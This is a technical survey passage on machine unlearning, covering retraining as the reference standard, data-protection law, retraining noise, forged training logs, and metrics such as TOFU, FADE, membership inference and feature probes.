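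Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model solves 70% of new competition problems, and a model retrained without the forbidden solutions would solve 55%. A corrected model that still solves 70% still benefits from those solutions, even if it never reproduces any of them. To meet the definition, its score has to fall to about 55%. If the score falls to 40%, the correction has removed ability that the model would have had without the solutions. But if the retrained model also solved 70%, because it learned the same skill from the rest of the data, the corrected model's score should stay at 70%.

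The 70% alone therefore doesn't show whether the correction worked. Neither does a test on the forbidden solutions, because a model could pass it by refusing to answer. Yoon and colleagues recommend testing on new problems and comparing the result with the retrained model's score. Without a retrained model, or at least a good estimate of its score, we can't tell how much of the skill the correction should remove.

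One could object that nobody owns the ability to do mathematics, and that the wrong lay in copying the solutions. A court that took this view might be satisfied if the model no longer reproduced them. The other company could reply that its competitor would then keep the skill it had taken the solutions to gain. The definition of unlearning identifies which part of the skill came from the solutions, but whether the developer should lose that part depends on the purpose of the remedy. Yoon and colleagues accept that a correction designed to preserve the skill may be very useful, and object only to calling it unlearning.

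Poisoned data raises the same issue without the conflict, because everyone wants the behaviour derived from it gone. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing methods often failed to remove that behaviour, even though the forget set contained only poisoned examples.

### When a retrained model is not what people want

Even a perfect copy of the retrained model may disappoint the person who made the request, because the removed information may still be available from the rest of the data. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data includes people's holiday photographs from places like Disney World, but no unlicensed copies of the copyrighted drawings of Mickey Mouse. Bogen and colleagues show that it can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. Similarly, a model retrained without any of a patient's records might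 infer the patient's illness from the records of similar patients and an address that the user typed in.

Yoon and colleagues reply that if the permitted data contains the information, both the retrained model and a properly corrected one should be able to use it. That is a good answer to someone who never agreed to the use of their records, but it does not help someone who is worried about what strangers can find out.

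A retrained model may also produce plausible falsehoods where the original model was right, because it was trained without the data that contained the facts. Yoon and colleagues regard this as an expected result of removing information, and say the test is whether the corrected model behaves as the retrained one would. By that test, a false answer can be a sign of success, just as a shared mistake was for Cao and Yang. But if the false answer is an invented criminal record, the person it names would have a new reason to complain.

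Many people who ask for deletion would therefore prefer that the model give no answer. Yoon and colleagues agree that preventing disclosure is often enough, but consider it a different aim with a different test. They use this distinction to sort existing benchmarks. TOFU, which uses invented authors, compares the corrected model with a retrained one, although several later papers used TOFU without that comparison. MUSE, another benchmark for language models, includes a retrained model but uses it only to test for privacy leaks. For memorised text, a lower MUSE score counts as better, so a model that refuses everything can do better than the retrained model. WMDP has no retrained reference because it aims to reduce a dangerous ability, not to delete particular data.

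Unlike retraining without the data, filtering outputs also requires the system to keep some of the information. A filter can't block pictures of Spider-Man unless it can recognise him, so information about him has to stay somewhere in the system even if the developer removes it from the model. A filter would not satisfy someone who objects to a company holding their data at all.

The most practical objection is that nobody will retrain one of the largest models to check a correction. Yoon and colleagues respond by separating the definition of success from how to test it. Developers who cannot build Train(R) can use a substitute, such as a smaller model trained both with and without the data, or a copy of the model saved just before the forget set entered training, but they should state what the substitute leaves out. This seems right, since the expense of retraining has no bearing on whether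 a correction worked. But for the largest models, a claim to have met the definition then usually rests on extrapolation.

In the replies to all four objections, retraining remains the test of whether the data's influence is gone, though some people who want data "forgotten" admittedly care about something else.

### What data protection law asks for

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased. According to Bogen and colleagues, it is still very much up for debate whether this right covers models trained on the data, as unlearning researchers often assume. They also note that deleting a whole model at one person's request would be an extreme interpretation, since the model also learned from thousands of other people's data. In a 2019 case about search results, the EU's highest court required Google to stop showing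 certain links to users in Europe, but not necessarily to delete the information from its storage, which is closer to filtering a model's output than to retraining the model.

Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, when a model counts as anonymous and what follows if a developer trained it on unlawfully processed data. In its opinion, the EDPB (2024) leaves national authorities a range of remedies. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2024), these include imposing a fine and ordering the erasure of part or all of the data set, or of the model itself. Whether erasing a model is proportionate can depend on whether it can be retrained. Retraining is used here as a reason for or against a penalty, not as a measure of whether a correction worked.

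CNIL, the French regulator, comes closest to naming retraining without the data as the standard. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) calls retraining the most effective technique for erasing or correcting personal data in a model. The guidance applies to models from which someone could extract personal data, and lets developers collect several requests and retrain periodically. Developers normally have one month to respond, or three in complex cases. If retraining would take longer, they can use a filter until the next version is ready.

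But the obligation depends on what is proportionate. In one of CNIL's examples, a public figure asks the developer of a large language model to erase their data. Because retraining would be very expensive and the model gives the public accurate information about people in office, the developer may in principle refuse. In another, a model for insurance companies reveals how much a customer received for a claim, and the developer has to offer a solution. Where retraining is disproportionate, CNIL recommends filters, if the developer can show that users cannot get around them. It prefers general rules that keep personal data out of the model's answers over a list of the people who complained, which would itself be sensitive. Developers who can no longer identify people in their training data do not have to keep that data just to make retraining possible, so in some cases nobody will be able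 to build Train(R).

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission went further, ordering a company to delete the data of users who had closed their accounts, along with the models and algorithms derived from it. Sekhari and colleagues took this to suggest that companies must retrain their models without such data. As they describe it, however, the order required deletion, and a company can delete a model without training a replacement.

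GDPR also includes a right to have wrong data corrected, and CNIL mentions wrong annotations in a training set as an example. For such a request, the natural reference would be a model retrained with the corrected labels, since the person wants the record corrected rather than removed.

CNIL thus recommends retraining as a method but does not require other corrections to match its result. Its guidance allows for better techniques as research advances, but gives no value of ε or other measure of how close a model corrected with one of them would have to be to a retrained model.

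## How much retrained models differ from one another

The formal definition of unlearning compares a corrected model with every model that retraining could produce, but most experiments retrain only once. Models retrained on the same data can differ from one another, and these differences are called retraining noise. If two retrained models can differ by five points on a test, a corrected model that differs from one of them by five points may be no worse than another retrained model. A large difference from one retrained model is therefore weak evidence of a poor correction until someone has measured the retraining noise.

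### Why the same data gives different models

Training randomises the starting weights and the order of the batches, and often alters the examples at random too, such as by flipping photographs left to right. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, fixes all these choices, so a developer who reuses the seed repeats them.

The hardware adds differences that the seed does not control. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads and may combine the parts in a different order each time. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural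 Network Optimization* (2021) measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one such operation. Thousands of training steps can amplify this difference. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model.

Developers can force a fixed order, which made the operations about 15% slower in the 2021 test. The run then repeats exactly on the same machine, but Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that it may not on another type of GPU. Models trained on different GPU types can have similar accuracy and still give very different predictions for individual inputs, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024).

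Even if training were exactly repeatable, the retrained model would not be unique, because a different seed would produce a different model and no seed is the correct one. Some experiments reuse the original model's seed for the retrained model. *RULER* (2026) does this so that differences in the models' internal representations reflect the correction and not the random starting weights. This removes some of the noise, but probably not all, because leaving out the forget set changes which examples are batched together.

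### How large the differences are

Retrained models often differ little in their average scores. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a language model with three seeds and got averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over a range of tests, but on one grammar test the three models' scores spanned 1.6 points. The training method being studied seemed to lower the grammar score by 0.3 points with one seed and raise it by 0.9 with another. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes, and found them mostly consistent, with a few outliers. Someone who retrains only once can't tell whether the result is an outlier.

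Retrained models also differ more on some words than on others, which an average doesn't show. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models with different seeds gave to the next word. The models agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the", and least on rare words, nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they differed more at the end of training than at the start. Larger models grew more alike late in training, while the smallest hardly did. In unlearning, the forget set often consists of names and facts that are rare in the rest of the data, so retraining noise may be largest on the text used to test whether unlearning worked.

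Corrected models also vary, often more than retrained ones. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers with 75 seeds and ran each correction ten times on each classifier. One method, SSD, weakens the weights that matter most for the forget set. It involves no randomness, so earlier papers ran it once, on one trained model. After Lanyon and colleagues fixed a mistake in SSD's published code, the corrected models' accuracy on the forget set had a standard deviation of roughly 21 points across training seeds, while the retrained models typically varied much less.

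If an experimenter trains I models and corrects each of them J times, the variance of the average score is

variance = (σ²_train + σ²_correct / J) / I

where σ²_train is the variance that comes from the training seed and σ²_correct the variance that comes from the correction's own random choices. Raising J, as many papers do, shrinks only the second term. Lanyon and colleagues estimate that a 95% confidence interval two points wide for SSD's forget accuracy would need about 1,750 trained models on average, while for random labelling a single one is enough. Longer corrections can make matters worse. When *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* repeated its corrections with four seeds, the results were close together for the first few steps and then drifted steadily apart.

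### An example with five retrained models

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer retrains a model five times without the forget set, and the five models score 71, 73, 74, 72 and 75% on that set. These scores differ from one another by two points on average and by as much as four. A corrected model that scores 70% would look like a failure if the developer compared it only with the last retrained model, which scores five points higher.

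The mean of the five scores is 73%. Their standard deviation is √(10/4), or about 1.6 points, where 10 is the sum of the squared distances from the mean. A 95% prediction interval gives the range in which a sixth retrained model would probably fall:

73 ± 2.78 × 1.58 × √(1 + 1/5) = 73 ± 4.8

The factor 2.78 comes from Student's t-distribution. It allows for the uncertainty of estimating a spread from only five runs and assumes that the scores roughly follow a bell curve. The interval runs from about 68 to 78%, so the corrected model is indistinguishable from a retrained one on this measure.

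A corrected model can score within the interval for retrained models even if the correction didn't work. The untouched model's score shows how much the test can detect. If the untouched model scores 95%, far outside the interval, the test can detect a model that still has the data's full influence. If it scores 77%, it also passes, and the test is useless for this forget set. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) recommends reporting the untouched model as a control for a similar reason. It also warns that matching single numbers does not prove equivalence to retraining, because that requires comparing distributions.

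The second case is common when the forget set is small. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models on two data sets to study the deletion of single examples. Retraining had certainly removed each example, yet many deletions left no detectable trace in the models' predictions. In one experiment, 7.8% of the deletions became detectable only when the test used more of the models' internal activations.

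Testing more corrected models would make it easier to detect a difference from retraining. A single score of 70% would not be unusual for a retrained model. But if the developer corrected five separately trained models, and they averaged 70% with the same spread as the retrained ones, the three-point difference between the averages would exceed the 2.3 points that chance would normally explain.

### A test that the retrained model failed

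Yang and Yeung built retraining noise into their standard. They ran the experiment on nine open language models from five families, with roughly 0.4 to 1.7 billion weights each, using five seeds per model. They call each of the 45 combinations of model and seed a cell. In each cell, they taught the model eight invented facts mixed with ordinary Wikipedia text. Four facts were to be forgotten (the forget set) and four were to be kept. Without the facts to keep, a correction could forget perfectly by restoring the base model, which had not learned any of the invented facts. They trained each cell's reference model on the same stream of text without the forget facts. They then applied five correction methods with various settings, which produced 820 candidate corrections, 16 or 20 per cell.

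They measured how well a model knew a fact by its loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The loss is measured in nats, and a loss one nat lower means p is e (about 2.7) times as large.

To measure the noise, Yang and Yeung retrained the reference three times in one cell from each of the five families and compared the losses fact by fact. For each family, they took the 90th percentile of the gaps between retrained models, the size that only one gap in ten exceeds. The median of these percentiles was 0.93 nats, and a gap that large means the probability of a right answer differs by a factor of 2.5. The percentiles ranged from 0.82 nats to 2.92 nats, the latter a factor of almost 19. These figures are uncertain because each family had only three retrainings.

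The first certificate had fixed thresholds. A corrected model had to pass a screen for leftover knowledge, have a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the facts to keep, and pass a "round trip" test. The test was to teach the model the forgotten facts again and check that its behaviour on other text returned to within 0.5 nats of the untouched model's. A model that the correction had permanently damaged would fail this test. Only three of the 820 candidates met all three conditions.

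This result is less damning for the correction methods than it looks, because the reference model did hardly any better. It passed all three parts in only 1 of 45 cells. It met the threshold for the facts to keep in 11 cells, while the untouched model, which had received the full training, met it in only 4. The untouched model's median loss on those facts was 1.2 nats, so the certificate required corrections to preserve knowledge that the model had never had.

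Yang and Yeung then replaced the fixed thresholds with distances from what the reference and the untouched model achieved. For the forgotten facts, the condition became

|median change in the corrected model − median change in the reference| ≤ δ

where the change is the loss on a fact minus the base model's loss on it, and δ is the retraining noise of that model family. With similar allowances in the other parts, 38 candidates passed, in 15 of the 45 cells. In the other 30 cells the certificate approved nothing.

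However, 29 of the 38 candidates came from Qwen, the family with the noisiest retraining. When Yang and Yeung applied the smallest tolerance, 0.82 nats, to every family, four candidates remained. A noisy training procedure thus makes the standard easier to meet. This is consistent with the definition of unlearning, because if retrained models vary widely, corrected ones can too, but it makes the 15 cells a poor measure of how good the corrections were.

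### Why matching the reference can reward leftover knowledge

A common check is to compare the corrected model with the reference on the phrasings used in both training and the correction. Suppose a model learned the invented sentence "The capital of Zorvia is Plim". A correction may raise the loss on this sentence to the reference's level, while the model still readily completes "The government of Zorvia sits in" with "Plim".

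Yang and Yeung took candidates that matched the reference well on the trained phrasings and tested them on new ones. The loss on the forgotten facts averaged 2.82 nats below the loss on a fact the model had never learned, which means the right answer was about 17 times as probable as it should have been.

The check also ranks such candidates above better ones. One method, KL reversion, trains the model to respond to the forgotten facts as the base model would and to the other facts as the untouched model would. On the phrasings that the check covers, it came about twice as close to the reference as gradient ascent did, but most of its candidates retained the forgotten facts in new phrasings. Methods that edit the weights more directly tended to remove a fact in all its phrasings, but they damaged the facts to keep, and the check counts that damage. In the 15 cells with a certified candidate,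 the candidate that ranked best on the trained phrasings was 5.17 nats from the reference on new phrasings, against 0.80 for the one selected using the certificate. The 0.80 is low partly because the certificate selects on new phrasings, but that selection doesn't affect the 5.17, which is far outside the retraining noise.

### A screen that needs no retrained model

The screen for leftover knowledge works without the reference. It uses the same change in loss from the base model, measured on new phrasings, to compare the four forgotten facts with 16 other invented facts that no model was trained on. If a correction has only damaged the model, the loss rises on both groups. If the changes are clearly lower for the forgotten facts than for the unseen ones, the model still retains some information about the forgotten facts.

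A rank test decides what counts as clearly lower. It sorts the 20 changes and calculates the probability that four facts picked at random would rank so low. Testing 20 candidates at once requires a probability below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. With 16 unseen facts, there are 4,845 ways to choose four places out of 20, so the smallest possible probability is 1/4,845, or about 0.0002. This design excluded 498 of the 820 candidates. An earlier design with only four unseen facts could not have excluded any, however much they had retained, because four places out of eight can be chosen in only 70 ways, which gives a minimum of 0.014.

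On a final held-out set of phrasings, the screen rejected the untouched model in all 45 cells and accepted the reference in 44. Passing the screen is still weak evidence of success, since only 28% of the candidates that passed were within 0.93 nats of a model that had never learned the facts. This is because the screen tests only for too much knowledge and accepts models that have moved too far in the other direction.

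Yang and Yeung also tried to defeat the screen. They first subtracted a fixed amount from the untouched model's scores for the answer words, which hides the knowledge without removing it. The screen accepted this model in 28 of 45 cells, and the recalibrated tests that only query the model, without training it further, still accepted it in 12. They also sent questions that named a forgotten subject to the base model and all other questions to the untouched one. The screen rejected this setup in 35 of the 45 cells.

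The screen based on unseen facts fails in the opposite direction when a model can guess the forgotten facts. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, the retrained model had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the removed answers, apparently because it had learned the style from the other authors' answers. The loss on unseen questions was around 8 nats. No reasonable correction could reach that level, and the screen rejected all 16 candidates with each of three seeds. Yang and Yeung prove more generally that, without the retrained reference, a tester can reliably pick an adequate correction only if the available measurements determine how much the reference would know. The proof rests on strong assumptions about how candidates rank, but the TOFU case alone shows that unseen facts are not always a fair substitute for retraining.

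### Why the weights alone cannot prove deletion

All of these tests compare a corrected model with retrained ones. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021; published at USENIX Security 2022), Thudi, Jia and colleagues argued that no one can prove anything about a model's training data from the finished model, because the same weights can arise with or without a given example.

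Their argument starts from a single training step, which shifts the weights by the average of the updates that the examples in a batch call for. Different batches can have nearly the same average. Let μ be the mean update over all possible examples, σ² the total variance of the updates around it, and b the number of examples in a batch. Then

Pr[distance between the batch's update and μ ≥ ε] ≤ σ² / (b·ε²)

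If the updates from two batches are both within ε of μ, they are within 2ε of each other. The bound on the right shrinks as the batch size b grows, so when batches are large enough, almost any batch can replace another from the same source.

Suppose a company has kept a log of its training, with the weights and the batch at every step, and someone asks it to delete a photograph. The company can replace each logged batch that contains the photograph with one that doesn't but gives nearly the same update. The new log then describes a training run without the photograph that ends in the same weights. An auditor who repeats the steps has to allow small errors because of hardware noise. If the substitutes stay within that allowance, the log passes, and the company can claim to have deleted the photograph without having changed the model. In a test on a small network for reading handwritten digits,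 Thudi and colleagues found substitute batches of 1,000 images whose error was around 10⁻⁶.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, and that an auditor has to check that the company ran it. This objection defeats definitions that call a correction successful when its weights could have come from retraining. It is weaker against the definition with ε and δ, which depends on how often the normal training procedure produces each model. Thudi and colleagues can make those frequencies match too, but only by choosing batches in an unusual way that depends on the original data, and a company that did so would no longer be following the procedure that defines the reference. But nobody can determine those frequencies from one set of weights, so an auditor using this definition would still have to check the procedure.

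Later replies concern the log. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta et al., 2023) gives conditions under which no other data could have produced exactly the same step, and reports that they held at every step sampled. An auditor who tolerates no error would therefore catch the forgery, but would need the original hardware and software. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi et al., 2024) considers auditors who don't have them, and measures how much honest repetitions differ. For the digit-reading network, the error was about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of GPU and 10⁻⁷ on a different type. With the fixed-order setting, it fell to zero on the same type but was 10⁻⁶ across types.

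When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error at ordinary precision. Replacing one example in a large batch was sometimes much harder to detect, with errors from about 10 to nearly 100,000 times the honest level. In one low-precision format, the error could be as small as the noise. But the forger has to succeed every time the example appears, including early in training, when its effect is large. An auditor who has the log and knows the noise level can therefore usually detect current forgeries, but may miss them if the tolerance is too generous. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) reports forged logs that reliably pass at a tolerance of 10⁻³, while an auditor who demands 10⁻⁸ could reject an honest company that trained on a different GPU.

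The newest approach removes the hardware noise. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights using operations that add numbers in the same order on every supported machine. Anyone can repeat a step on different hardware and compare the results bit for bit, so the tolerance can be zero. Larger developers are moving in a similar direction. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end. *zkUnlearner* (2025) responds more directly to the proposal of Thudi and colleagues by using cryptographic proofs that a company carried out the stated unlearning procedure.

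Such evidence could establish that the forget set played no part in a retrained model, but if the company used a correction instead, it would establish only which procedure the company ran. Determining whether that procedure produces models like the retrained ones would still require a statistical comparison of several models of each kind.

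## Measuring closeness to the retrained model

There are several ways to check whether a corrected model matches a retrained one. Two models that give the same answers can still differ in their confidence, the internal features they use to reach those answers, or their response to further training. Most measures cover only one of these properties, and in recent experiments some corrected models matched retrained ones on one measure but differed greatly on another.

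### Accuracy and answers

The simplest measure is the accuracy gap, the corrected model's accuracy minus the retrained model's. Researchers usually report it for the forget set, the retain set and new test examples. A low score on the forget set is the right target only if the retrained model also scores low there. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) point out that a retrained model will fail on a forget set that contains a whole class of images, because it never learned that class. It will still do well on a forget set of randomly chosen ordinary images. If the forget set consists of examples that the original model got wrong, nobody can predict the retrained model's score.

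An accuracy gap depends only on each model's top answer. TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, uses probabilities instead. For each question about a removed author, it calculates

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded right answer

Each probability is an average per token (a word or part of a word), so that long answers don't score lower just because of their length. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the right one gets 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, which clearly favors the right answer. A model that was never trained on text about the author has no basis for favoring the right answer, so its ratio should usually be closer to 1.

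TOFU then compares the ratios of the corrected and retrained models with a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible value, the test compares the share of ratios below that value in the two models, and it takes the largest difference. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. TOFU reports the base-10 logarithm of the p-value as "forget quality", so 0 is the best score and −2 means a p-value of 0.01. Because the test doesn't match ratios by question, a corrected model could retain too much about one author, lose too much about another, and still pass if its overall distribution of ratios is close to the retrained model's.

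The score also depends on the wording of the right answer, as Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) show in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*. They used gradient ascent to remove 1% of TOFU from a language model with 8 billion weights. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still answered, word for word, that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The same model scored far worse when it was tested with the original answers instead of the reworded ones.

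That example is weaker than it looks, because −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, so the test still rejected the model. It mainly shows that a better forget quality isn't necessarily progress. Their more damaging result involves a method called IHL. With 10% of TOFU removed, IHL came close to a perfect forget quality, but when asked about the profession of a removed author's father, the model was most likely to repeat "the" over and over.

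Cho and colleagues propose a replacement, FADE, that needs no prepared answers. Both models write their own answers to each question, and FADE measures how probable each model finds the other's:

FADE = average of ln(p_retrained / p_corrected) over the retrained model's answers + average of ln(p_corrected / p_retrained) over the corrected model's answers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a retrained model guesses "dermatologist" 60% of the time and "photographer" 40%, and the corrected model reverses these percentages, so FADE is 0.16. Now suppose the retrained model says "dermatologist" 59% of the time, "photographer" 40% and "I don't know" 1%, while the corrected model says "I don't know" 98% of the time and each profession 1%. FADE is then about 8.3. Both corrected models have lost the fact, but only the first, which still guesses a profession, behaves like a model that never learned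 it.

Cho and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question. They also calculated FADE between models retrained with different seeds, to allow for retraining noise. Three retrained models gave the answer "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" probabilities between 15% and 41%. Their probabilities for "a professional videographer" differed more, with 30% from one model and 0.2% from another. The corrected models gave each of the ten most likely guesses a probability of at most about one in a million. No correction brought FADE near the level between retrained models, and gradient ascent moved the model further away the longer it ran.

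The same thing happened with image generators. A common test for removing a painter's style is to request pictures in that style and count how many a separate classifier fails to recognise. Two methods scored 98% and 100% for Van Gogh. But when asked for a Van Gogh, retrained models produce pictures in a consistent wrong style. The corrected models produced pictures with no particular style, so an observer could work out which painter had been removed. FADE was about 2 between two retrained models, 108 for the untouched model, and 209 and 328 for the two corrected models.

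FADE counts both damage to the model and leftover knowledge, so a high FADE does not show that the model retains any knowledge. A model that only repeats "the", for example, can have a high FADE but reveals no one's profession. Counting both is appropriate for a test of equivalence, but someone worried only about leaks needs a different measure.

### Membership inference

A membership inference attack is a method for guessing whether an example was in a model's training data. The basic version flags an example if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, because loss tends to be lower on training examples. After a successful correction, the attack should flag removed examples no more often than comparable examples that were never used in training.

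An attack that uses one loss threshold for all examples is weak. A model can have a low loss on an ordinary photograph of a cat that it never trained on, and a fairly high loss on a blurred one that it did train on. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called the single-threshold approach a population attack and compared it with a per-example attack in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*. In the per-example attack, the attacker uses many models to estimate the output to expect for each example if a correction had removed it, and if it had never been in the training data. Against two leading corrections, a commonly used population attack was right less than 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The per-example attack was right more than 70% of the time. The corrections had also made over half of the remaining training examples easier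 to identify, which is bad for people who never asked for a correction.

MUSE, the benchmark that uses a retrained model to test for privacy leaks, builds the comparison into its score. It starts from the probability that a randomly chosen removed passage looks less familiar to the model than a randomly chosen passage the model never saw. This probability is the area under the attack's error curve (AUC). MUSE then calculates

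privacy leakage = (AUC of the corrected model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model

A retrained model has seen neither passage, so its AUC should be near 0.5. If the corrected model's AUC is 0.1, the result is −80%, and the model still recognises the removed text. If the AUC is 0.9, the result is +80%, and the removed text looks suspiciously unfamiliar. Either result reveals that the model was corrected. However, the score averages over all passages, so a few that remain memorised may hardly affect it.

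Many papers ignore the second kind of failure and count a lower attack score as better. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) used several methods to remove one class of images from a classifier. The attack score was 81.1% for the untouched model and 26.3% for a retrained one. SSD, which weakens the weights most important to the forget set, lowered the score to 4.9%. That is about 21 points below the score the model should have had, yet the usual convention ranks SSD above retraining.

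The 2023 competition at NeurIPS tried to estimate ε itself, the number that limits how well any observer can tell corrected models from retrained ones. Triantafillou and colleagues trained many models on all the faces and many without the forget set, and ran each entry on all the full models. For each removed photograph, they recorded how confident every model was in the right answer, which gave one set of numbers for the corrected models and one for the retrained models. They then tried many simple rules for telling the two sets apart. If a is the share of corrected models that a rule takes for retrained ones, and b the share of retrained models that it takes for corrected ones, the estimate is

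ε ≈ the larger of ln((1 − δ − a) / b) and ln((1 − δ − b) / a)

With a = 10%, b = 30% and δ = 0, the two values are 1.1 and 1.9, so the estimate is 1.9. They kept the highest estimate for each photograph, because a correction has to withstand the best attack. Some rules used two thresholds, because the confidence of corrected models was sometimes much more or much less spread out than that of retrained models, and one threshold could not separate the two.

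An entry's final score combined the estimates for all photographs and multiplied the result by the entry's accuracy relative to the retrained model's. As written, the formula raises the score of a corrected model that is more accurate than the retrained one, which is odd in a test of equivalence.

The number of models limits how reliable the estimate can be. With 100 models of each kind and δ = 0, a rule that misjudges one corrected model and one retrained model gives an ε of about 4.6, and a rule that misjudges none gives an infinite ε. A small estimate means that these rules failed to distinguish corrected models from retrained ones using one number per photograph, but a better attack might still succeed.

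Later work has mostly looked for better attacks. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses separate attacks to measure privacy and closeness to retraining. The privacy attacker sees only the corrected model and guesses whether an example was removed or was never in the training data. The closeness attacker guesses whether an output came from a corrected model or a retrained one. A correction can do well on privacy and badly on closeness, so one number cannot represent both.

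They also choose especially vulnerable examples, because most examples in a random sample are easy to protect. When the correction used gradient ascent, they identified at least 20% of the removed images while wrongly flagging 1% of images the model had never seen; guessing would have identified 1% of the removed images. At the same false alarm rate, they identified up to 54% of short sequences removed from a language model.

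### Internal features

Most of an image classifier's network turns the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer, called the head, turns the features into a label. A correction that changes only the head can stop the model from answering "cat" while the features still separate cats from everything else.

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) froze the features of corrected models and trained a new head on them, a method known as a linear probe. On CIFAR-10 with one class removed, random labelling had lowered accuracy on that class from 94.0% to zero. Training a new head raised it back to 92.5%.

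The same probe scored 77.4% on the features of a retrained model, so the 92.5% score does not mean that unlearning failed completely. Features learned from the other nine classes are evidently good enough to recognise most pictures of the tenth, and only the 15-point difference between the two scores is evidence of leftover influence. NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, scored 67.1%, so its features had become worse at recognising the removed class than those of a model that never saw it. On CIFAR-100, even the untouched model scored only 75.0%, below the retrained model's 85.2%. Lowering the probe score could therefore move a model away from the retrained one.

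Yong and colleagues made the comparison more careful by using ten retrained models instead of one. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which calculates how similar a model's features are for each pair of images, then compares this pattern of similarities between two models. A value of 1 means the patterns are the same. The order in which each model stores its features doesn't affect the result.

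On the removed class, CKA between retrained models ranged from 0.777 to 0.836. Another retrained model, not used to set this range, scored 0.800. The model corrected with SSD was 0% accurate on the removed class and 97.4% accurate on the rest, close to the retrained model's 0% and 98.7%, but its CKA was only 0.603. The uncorrected model scored 0.580, so the correction had hardly brought the features closer to those of a retrained model.

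Yong and colleagues repeated this for five further measures, such as whether the correction moved the average features in the same direction as retraining. To see how much the ranges depended on which ten models they had trained, they recalculated the ranges 10,000 times from random selections of the ten, and counted a model as different if it fell outside the range at least 95% of the time. Six of the seven corrections differed on all six measures, and the seventh differed on four. The extra retrained model stayed inside the range on five measures and was inconclusive on one, falling outside 18% of the time, which suggests that the test does not reject every model. They do not treat a result inside the range as proof of forgetting.

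*Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) goes further and asks which features are missing or left over. The experiments removed 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a fifth of the training data. Because individual features vary from one training run to the next, they compared groups of 20 models. They extracted the main patterns in each model's responses to a set of images, grouped similar patterns into features, and checked whether each feature of the retrained models had a counterpart in the corrected ones:

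feature discrepancy = √(Σ (w·d)²) / √(Σ w²)

Here w is the strength of a feature in the retrained models, and d measures how poorly the corrected models match that feature, from 0 for a good match to 1 for no match. Suppose the retrained models have two features, with strengths 4 and 1. The discrepancy is 0.24 if the corrected models lack only the weak feature and 0.97 if they lack only the strong one. A two-sided version also counts features that only the corrected models have.

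Representation Unlearning, which explicitly modifies the features, had the smallest accuracy gap from the retrained model but the largest two-sided discrepancy on the forget set. Its accuracy was 100.0% on the retain set, 2.8% on the forget set and 70.6% on test images, compared with 100.0%, 0.0% and 70.8% for the retrained model. The average gap is one percentage point, about half that of the next best method.

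Even when a corrected model's outputs are right, its features matter once someone changes the model. Dolgova and colleagues prove that if two models agree on every output but have different features, a single training step on the head can make them disagree. They then trained new heads on the frozen features to recognise 102 kinds of flower. Accuracy was 90.3% with the retrained model's features and 75.5% with those of a model corrected by random labelling, and it generally fell as more of the retrained features were missing. Restoring the missing features in one of the corrected models recovered most of the lost accuracy, while adding random features did not. This is good evidence that the mismatch in features itself causes the difference in behaviour.

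However, the flower test alone would have been misleading. The untouched model also does well on it, and the correction closest to retraining had changed the model so little that it still recognised 100% of the removed images.

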